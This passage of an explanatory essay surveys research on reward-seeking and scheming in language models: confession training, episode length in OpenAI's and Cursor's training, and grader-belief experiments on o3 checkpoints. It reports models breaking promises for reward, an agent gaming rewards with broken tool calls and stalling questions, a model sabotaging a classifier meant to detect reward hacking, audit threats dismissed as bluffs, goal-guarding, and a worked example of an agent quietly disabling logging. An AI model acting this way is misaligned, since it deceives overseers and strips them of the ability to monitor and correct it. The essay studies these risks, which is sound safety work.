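Across tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this figure as a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of violations that went unreported would be higher.

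Barak and colleagues later compared reports from before and after a newer round of training. The training made the model more likely to report that its bad behavior had broken a specific instruction, but it had little effect on reports when the model had behaved well. The reports appeared to get worse on one test, in which the model is told that a score above 50% will prevent its deployment. In most of the apparent failures, the model reported giving wrong answers but did not report that it was trying to stay below the limit.

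According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI used confession training 25% of the time, in place of training on the task itself. The judge doesn't need to know in advance whether the model broke a rule, so Barak and colleagues propose adding confessions to all of OpenAI's reinforcement learning environments. The blogger abhishuoza got a similar result in a small reproduction with a model of about 8 billion parameters. The model kept cheating in its answers while its confessions became more honest, and the confessions stayed honest even when it was told to lie, unless the instructions amounted to an explicit jailbreak.

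Because the two separate rewards train the same weights, an update that makes the reports more honest can also change the answers, even though the report reward does not multiply any answer token's gradient. Separate rewards also cannot guarantee honesty from a model that acts to protect an advantage in later tasks.

### What developers disclose about commercial models

Research papers usually give enough detail to trace each reward to the actions it affects, but companies' public statements about their products often don't. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (OpenAI, November 2025) describes a new coding model as the company's first "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows". The model does this through *compaction*, which compresses the session's history when the context fills up. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) lists code review, front-end programming,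 answering questions and preparing code changes among the tasks used in training.

This shows that training included work that continued across contexts, but it doesn't establish which contexts each reward covered. One final reward might have applied to every context, as in ReSum. A grader might instead have scored each context separately, or the model might have learned to compress its history by imitating good examples. With one final reward, an early note would get credit for a success many contexts later, whereas with separate scores it would get credit only from the score for the context in which the model wrote it.

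The figures for how long the model can work are also weak evidence about its incentivized episode, because a model can work for a day after training on much shorter tasks. OpenAI described the model as working over millions of tokens in a single task, and reported that it had worked for more than 24 hours in internal tests. The technology site The Decoder noted that OpenAI gave no details of those workloads.

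Cursor has described two kinds of training for its coding agent. In one, according to AI Engineer's summary of a company talk, the basic unit is one attempt to respond to a user's query, and training can start several attempts from the same query and files. This is the usual arrangement for critic-free training, in which one query is the task-defined episode and sibling attempts share a starting state.

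The other kind uses real customers. Cursor says each cycle of its "real-time RL" starts by collecting billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current model. The company turns these interactions into rewards, trains on them, and releases a new version about every five hours. According to a summary on daily.dev, a site for programmers, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

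If these measures also contributed to the reward, the incentivized episode for an edit continues after the agent finishes responding, until the software stops checking whether the edit is still there or the user's next message arrives. A check after three hours would make the episode much longer than a check after one minute, even though the user would see the same response. The five-hour cycle suggests that most rewards arrive within hours, but Cursor could also collect a delayed reaction in one cycle and use it in a later one.

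How the agent cheated is another clue to how much of the conversation each reward covered. According to daily.dev, it learned to avoid negative rewards by making broken tool calls, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Putting off an edit makes sense if each response has its own reward, because a response that asks a question isn't penalized for a bad edit in the next one. If the whole conversation shared one reward, the question would help only if it led to a better edit or if the edit never happened. The behavior therefore fits a reward that covers a short span, but it could also arise under a longer one if many users gave up after the question.

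Real customers' files also persist, unlike a simulator's. A note that the agent leaves in a project on Monday may help a newer version of the model on Tuesday, but an ordinary policy gradient would not credit the note for that later help. Mixing old and new policies could reward such notes by accident, but training mostly on the current version's data limits this mixing.

Cursor plans to adapt this training to longer tasks, which will make the five-hour cycle harder to keep. If a task takes eight hours and the user judges only the finished work, Cursor will have released at least one new version of the model before the reward arrives. It could wait for the user's verdict and train on actions from an older version, or reward parts of the task earlier and shorten the incentivized episode.

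## Evidence on whether trained models care past the episode

Events after the incentivized episode cannot affect the gradient, but a model may still come to care about them. Carlsmith describes several ways this could happen. Experiments since then have mostly measured whether models pursue a grader's approval, and they provide much less evidence about how far ahead a model looks when it does.

### Routes to a longer goal

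In the most common story about scheming, a model picks up a long-term goal because pursuing it also happens to earn reward within the episode. Carlsmith splits this story by whether the goal appears before or after the model gains *situational awareness*, an understanding of what it is and how its training works.

In the coin example, the model might develop the goal of getting coins over all time before it learns that there are other episodes. When it later learns how training works, it infers that an update could change this goal, and it starts aiming for reward to prevent that.

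Situational awareness could also develop before long-term goals. A model in training to do science may understand its situation for some time without exploiting it. Its goals keep shifting, and it decides to cooperate with training for now only once it wants to understand as much about the universe as it can. The order matters because tasks that penalize long-term goals work best before a model understands its training.

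In a third route, training produces the longer-term goal because that goal leads to scheming, and scheming gets more reward. Suppose a model is distracted from its task by wanting to satisfy its curiosity within the episode. If its curiosity extended over decades, the model might get more reward by doing the task well now so that it could explore later. Gradient descent can find this change only through small steps that each increase reward, and Carlsmith is unsure whether such steps exist. Making the model's curiosity slightly more patient gives it no reason to scheme if it still couldn't escape retraining in time to benefit. He compares the model to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family soon. A tiny change to the man's synapses probably wouldn't make him devote himself to the distant future. But Carlsmith doesn't rule this route out, because similar intuitions have misled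 people into thinking that eyes could not evolve.

A model may also have no definite goal for much of its training. It might have various habits and impulses that favor collecting coins, then reflect on them and decide that it wants coins over all time. Carlsmith notes that some people have arrived at very long-term goals through reflection, though many reflective people still choose short-term ones.

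### Whether longer episodes make longer goals likelier

Even if an agent's incentivized episode lasts a month, training can't punish the agent for ignoring the year five trillion, and it penalizes giving up reward during that month for the sake of that year. Carlsmith concludes that the basic argument against beyond-episode goals is as strong for a month-long episode as for a five-minute one.

He nevertheless thinks the month-long episode makes such goals somewhat more likely. An agent that trains on it gets more practice reasoning about distant consequences and becomes better at predicting them. If scheming requires forward-looking habits as well as a goal, long episodes will develop more of those habits. He also has a "very hazy" intuition that a model that already cares about a month is more likely to drop the time limit. He can't justify this intuition, and "five minutes" is not obviously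 a simpler idea than "a month".

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that seeks a grader's approval behaves like one that pursues what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

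The researchers described a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to code that uses list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python. A language model expanded the description into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and textbooks, and they fine-tuned the model under test on these documents. The documents described what the grader rewards but avoided showing AI systems acting on this information, so the model could not just imitate an example.

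The effect of teaching a model a single new belief was hard to interpret. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law favored list comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law and changed its coding style. Similarly, a model that learns of a grader's preference may assume that users share it.

The researchers therefore taught each model two opposing preferences. One copy learned that the grader prefers comprehensions while users prefer ordinary loops, and a second copy learned the reverse. Let R₁ be the share of the first copy's responses that use comprehensions, and R₂ the same share for the second copy. The measure is

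$$\Delta=\log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

Each term is the log odds that a copy uses comprehensions. A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The researchers pitted the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. They also tested single versus double quotation marks and two ways of handling errors.

They applied the method to intermediate versions, or *checkpoints*, of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that targeted only capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor trended upward between the early and late checkpoints. The gaps between the other parties changed little, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

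Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, but it couldn't complete the task without that tool. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

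The belief that the grader rewards completion roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's by nearly 70. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, reports a similar effect on a second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

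The researchers also tested the method on models whose motives they knew more about. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for each version. Redwood Research had separately trained a version to cheat for reward. That version shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

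The upward trend may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it and did not find the effect. The test used Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The Olmo 3 and o3 training runs differ in many ways, so the failed replication doesn't identify what made the o3 checkpoints more sensitive to their grader.

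### Why the grader test can't measure the span

Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their definition covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to protect another goal. Their design also can't distinguish a model that wants reward on this episode from one that wants reward on later ones, because the documents varied what the grader rewards without setting reward now against reward later. A reward-on-the-episode seeker would break the promise to get its reward, and so would a model that wants reward on every future run. A schemer might also break it to avoid an update that could change its goals.

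Researchers could extend the method to put present and later reward in conflict. In a second condition, the documents would teach the model that breaking a promise earns reward now but leads developers to change later tasks so that future runs earn much less. Models with different motives should then make different combinations of choices across conditions.

| What the model wants | Breaking the promise earns reward now | Breaking it earns reward now but costs more later |
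|---|---|---|
| What its developers intended | Keep it | Keep it |
| Reward on this episode | Break it | Break it |
| Reward over all episodes | Break it | Keep it |

A model that broke the promise only in the first condition would appear to care about later reward. A model that broke it in both might care only about this episode, or it might be hiding a motive that extends past it, because it expects an update and doesn't want to earn less than other rollouts. The comparison also fails if the model believes that the later runs share a reward with the current one, since they would then belong to the same episode.

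### An odd number for a reward

The forum post *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* also tests the o3 checkpoints, but in a much simpler setting. The prompt asks for a number and includes a field with a hint, contrary to the instructions, that an odd number will earn reward. The post's *gaming rate* is how often the model follows the hint.

This rate rose during training. The model followed the hint when the field had a name such as "score" or "grade", but not when it was called "cost" or "loss". The researchers also wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language that is hard to read, and the late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone and followed it. The late checkpoint sometimes exploited the hint even when it was instructed not to in increasingly emphatic terms.

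The researchers then told the model that auditors would examine a stated percentage of responses, and it still sometimes followed the hint when an audit was almost certain. In another version, they told it that a human would review its reasoning whenever it violated the instructions. The late checkpoint still didn't completely stop following the hint, and it often persuaded itself that the threat was a bluff.

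The post's author thought the correct interpretation of these checkpoints was "we can't tell what it is", and disagreed with the common reaction that they were merely reward-on-the-episode seekers and so less worrying than schemers. An honest test would be the usual way to find out, but almost any mention of reward led the model to speculate at length about what the testers wanted it to think they wanted, and nearly any motive could fit that reasoning. The author still doubted that this particular model was coherently pursuing a secret long-term goal, because it was not capable enough at long tasks.

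A commenter replied that the toy environment is itself close to an honest test, because a schemer would be foolish to reveal such an obvious flaw for a trivial reward. A model that does reveal it is therefore probably close to a reward-on-the-episode seeker. The author answered that nobody had yet trained the model to appear well-behaved, so it had no reason to see the behavior as a damaging confession. A model with a long-term goal might also have learned that going straight for reward nearly always works, and follow that rule without considering the goal each time. It might even expect, correctly, that developers wouldn't do expensive retraining over an odd number.

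The commenter's argument is good evidence against a careful, consistent schemer, but weaker evidence against a model with mixed motives and confused reasoning, which the transcripts seem to show. The threat of human review doesn't settle whether the model cared past the episode. A model that cared only about its current reward could ignore a review that came afterwards, without needing to decide that it was a bluff. But the prompt didn't specify whether the review could change the reward, so even that model had reason to worry about it.

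Redwood Research foresaw part of this difficulty. An honest test works only if the model believes the offer, and training against the model's behavior on such tests may simply teach it to disbelieve such offers.

### Weakening a classifier for other runs

One published transcript does involve an effect on other runs. Researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in its tasks for reward (*reward hacking*). They then asked it to write a prompt for a classifier to detect reward hacking and other worrying reasoning. The model reasoned about how to weaken the classifier without being obvious, and wrote a faulty prompt.

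Nobody was going to apply the classifier to the episode in which the model wrote it, so a reward-on-the-episode seeker would have gained nothing from the sabotage. A model that wanted future runs to keep earning reward by cheating would have had a motive. The follow-up to Redwood's essay on fitness-seekers cites the transcript as weak evidence that reward-seeking can extend past the episode. Its author cautions that the researchers built this model to cheat, although they used environments from real training.

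The sabotage can also be explained without any interest in later reward. The model may have learned to think of itself as a cheat, and so to oppose tools that detect cheating. Or it may have learned to do poor work while appearing to do good work. One could check by asking the same model to write a classifier unrelated to its own behavior, such as a spam filter. If it weakened that one too, a general habit of sabotage would explain both.

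Another experiment suggests a narrower motive. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts how Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The resulting model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated freely on graded tasks. On tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, refusing to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the open internet. It did misbehave in these ways when the prompt said there would be a grade and the environment contained a visible grader.

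A model that wanted reward over all future runs might have taken the chance to escape even with no grader present, since escaping could give it control over later rewards. Hacker Opus's refusal fits a motive triggered by a grader in the current task. However, it may have refused because its ordinary values were still intact when no grader was present, or because it expected any escape to fail.

### Isolated and interacting episodes

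The follow-up essay discusses which kind of reward-seeking is likely to result from training, starting with what a model believes about itself before reinforcement learning. Most text about AI refers to a system by one name, as if all its copies were a single individual. Developers may reinforce this view by training the model to have a consistent personality. When a model with this view of itself first learns to seek reward, it may want reward for every copy of its weights.

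Whether training corrects a desire for reward beyond the episode depends on whether episodes affect one another. In the daily dilemma, an agent that wants reward over all episodes gives up one unit so that the next day's agent gets 10, and training on one-day rollouts penalizes it for the lost unit. If the agent couldn't make this trade, nothing would penalize the desire, and it could survive without the agent trying to hide it.

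Language-model training may soon include more situations where an agent can give up reward in its own episode to raise reward in others. If several agents work on one codebase and each is rewarded for its own part, an agent that helps another loses time on its own work. If both agents are in the same group, a group-mean baseline makes the penalty larger. An agent might also try to raise future rewards by altering an evaluator or leaving clues for later runs. This uses up actions, a monitor may detect it, and any extra reward goes to other episodes. The separate reward for confessions creates a similar conflict.

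Penalties like these can change the model's motive or train the model to conceal it. In the daily dilemma, an agent that conceals its motive keeps its unit every day during training and starts giving only when it expects no more updates. The follow-up essay calls this *goal-guarding*.

A change of motive is more likely than concealment for several reasons. Wanting reward on this episode is very similar to wanting it on all episodes, so a small change in the model's idea of itself may convert one into the other. Concealment also requires a model that wants reward for all its copies to pass up benefits that are always within reach, such as covering for another copy, and training may remove the motive before the model learns restraint. By comparison, a model that wants to fill the world with paperclips loses little by waiting, because it knows that it can't do so during training. A model that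 guards its goal also puts effort into reasoning that earns no reward, and it may mistakenly believe that training is over.

Other considerations favor goal-guarding. A model that wants reward has already learned to predict what its overseers will do, which is much of the skill that goal-guarding requires. Developers also discard models that misbehave in tests. A goal-guarding model takes care to pass these tests because it wants to avoid being discarded, while a reward-on-the-episode seeker has no such motive. If the wider motive appears first, the model may protect it before any narrower motive forms.

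The essay's author gives a 55% credence to models that want reward only on the current episode, 25% to models that look beyond it and guard the goal, and 20% to models that look beyond it without guarding the goal. These are one person's judgments, not measured frequencies. The author favors the motive limited to one episode because near-future models will probably be bad at guarding goals, their ideas of themselves seem easy to change, and some interaction between episodes seems likely. A small piece of evidence is that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes expressed concern about a conversation ending, as if it identified with that one conversation. The author would want to know how often training responds to a failed strategy by changing the goal behind it rather than only the strategy.

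The essay's 25% also covers different models from Carlsmith's estimate of about 25% for scheming. His applies to goal-directed, situationally aware models with any long-term goal, while the essay's applies only to models that already seek reward.

### What varied training favors

Developers train models on many kinds of task, which may encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

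Training in more varied environments can favor reward-seeking over tricks that work in only one environment. If developers divide a fixed budget of 10,000 rollouts evenly among 10 environments, such a trick can be reinforced in 1,000 rollouts, but if they use 1,000 environments, it can be reinforced in only 10. Working out what the grader rewards can help in every environment, so it can be reinforced in all 10,000 rollouts either way. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety let reward-seeking dominate even when it was very rare at the start.

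The prediction concerns reward-seeking in general and doesn't specify how far ahead the model looks. But the same reasoning suggests the effect of mixing episode lengths in training, for example by including ten-minute tasks, eight-hour tasks with one final reward, and tasks in which an agent can give up reward to help another episode.

| What the model pursues | Ten-minute tasks | Eight-hour tasks | Tasks that affect other episodes |
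|---|---|---|---|
| Reward within ten minutes | Does well | Does badly | Does well if they are short |
| Reward on the current episode, however long | Does well | Does well | Does well |
| Reward over all episodes | Does well | Does well | Loses reward unless it hides its motive |

Mixing short and long tasks penalizes a fixed ten-minute horizon, but only the tasks in the last column distinguish the two broader motives. Varied training without those tasks could therefore make a model more interested in reward without controlling how far that interest extends.

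A motive can also spread because it accompanies something useful. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyzes this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 if a rollout shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let w be the rollout's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The share of rollouts with the trait then changes by

$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(w,s)$$

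The researchers trained a small policy with GRPO, varying the correlation between the trait and good actions while keeping the reward function the same. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, and the equation closely matched these changes.

Suppose a model mentions its future runs in 30% of its rollouts. It passes 60% of the time in those rollouts and 40% of the time in the others, because the same line of thought also makes it pay attention to the grader. If an update multiplies each rollout's probability by 1 + 0.1A, where A is the reward minus the average, the change is

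$$0.1\times0.3\times0.7\times(0.6-0.4)=0.0042$$

The share rises from 30% to 30.42% in one update and keeps rising as long as the correlation lasts. The calculation includes no reward from future runs. Collman anticipated this in his objection to Carlsmith's definition, when he argued that training can strengthen anything that goes with high reward. It is an open question whether concern for later episodes accompanies better performance in large models.

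### What a model takes its episode to be

After training, a model may receive no rewards, so a model that wants reward on its current episode has to decide what counts as an episode. Redwood Research suggests that it may act as though it were still in training, even when it has strong evidence that it is not. It would imagine the most plausible training situation given its past training.

The span used in training also shapes what the model later treats as an episode. An agent rewarded separately for each ticket will probably treat each ticket in a customer's office as an episode. An agent that received one reward for work across dozens of context windows might treat a three-month deployment as one long episode, even though no training run lasted that long.

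Even a small doubt can matter. Suppose an agent could quietly disable some logging. This would cost it 0.05 of reward on the current ticket, but would raise its total over the whole deployment by 1, after subtracting that cost. If the agent is 90% sure that its episode is the ticket, and gives a 10% chance to the whole deployment, the expected gain is

$$0.9\times(-0.05)+0.1\times1=+0.055$$

A reward-on-the-episode seeker with these beliefs would disable the logging. A developer who knew that every training episode lasted an afternoon would not have predicted this.

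A model's behavior can also depend on who it believes shares its reward. Companies may use one copy of a model to monitor another. Redwood Research expects a reward-on-the-episode seeker to report the other copy's misbehavior, because staying silent would risk its own reward and gain it nothing. If the monitor believes that both copies will receive one joint score, it may expect reporting to lower its own reward, which makes it a less reliable monitor.

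Motives can also change during deployment, because copies of a model may leave notes for one another in shared files or memory. A copy with longer-term aims has more reason to influence its successors than one that cares only about immediate reward. Redwood Research also worries about a model that mostly wants reward on its episode but has a slight interest in long-term power. An honest test would probably miss that interest, because the large immediate reward would outweigh it. The model could still undermine its developers in small ways while sacrificing almost no reward, and the prospect of being discovered months later would do little to deter it, since it cares mostly about the current episode.
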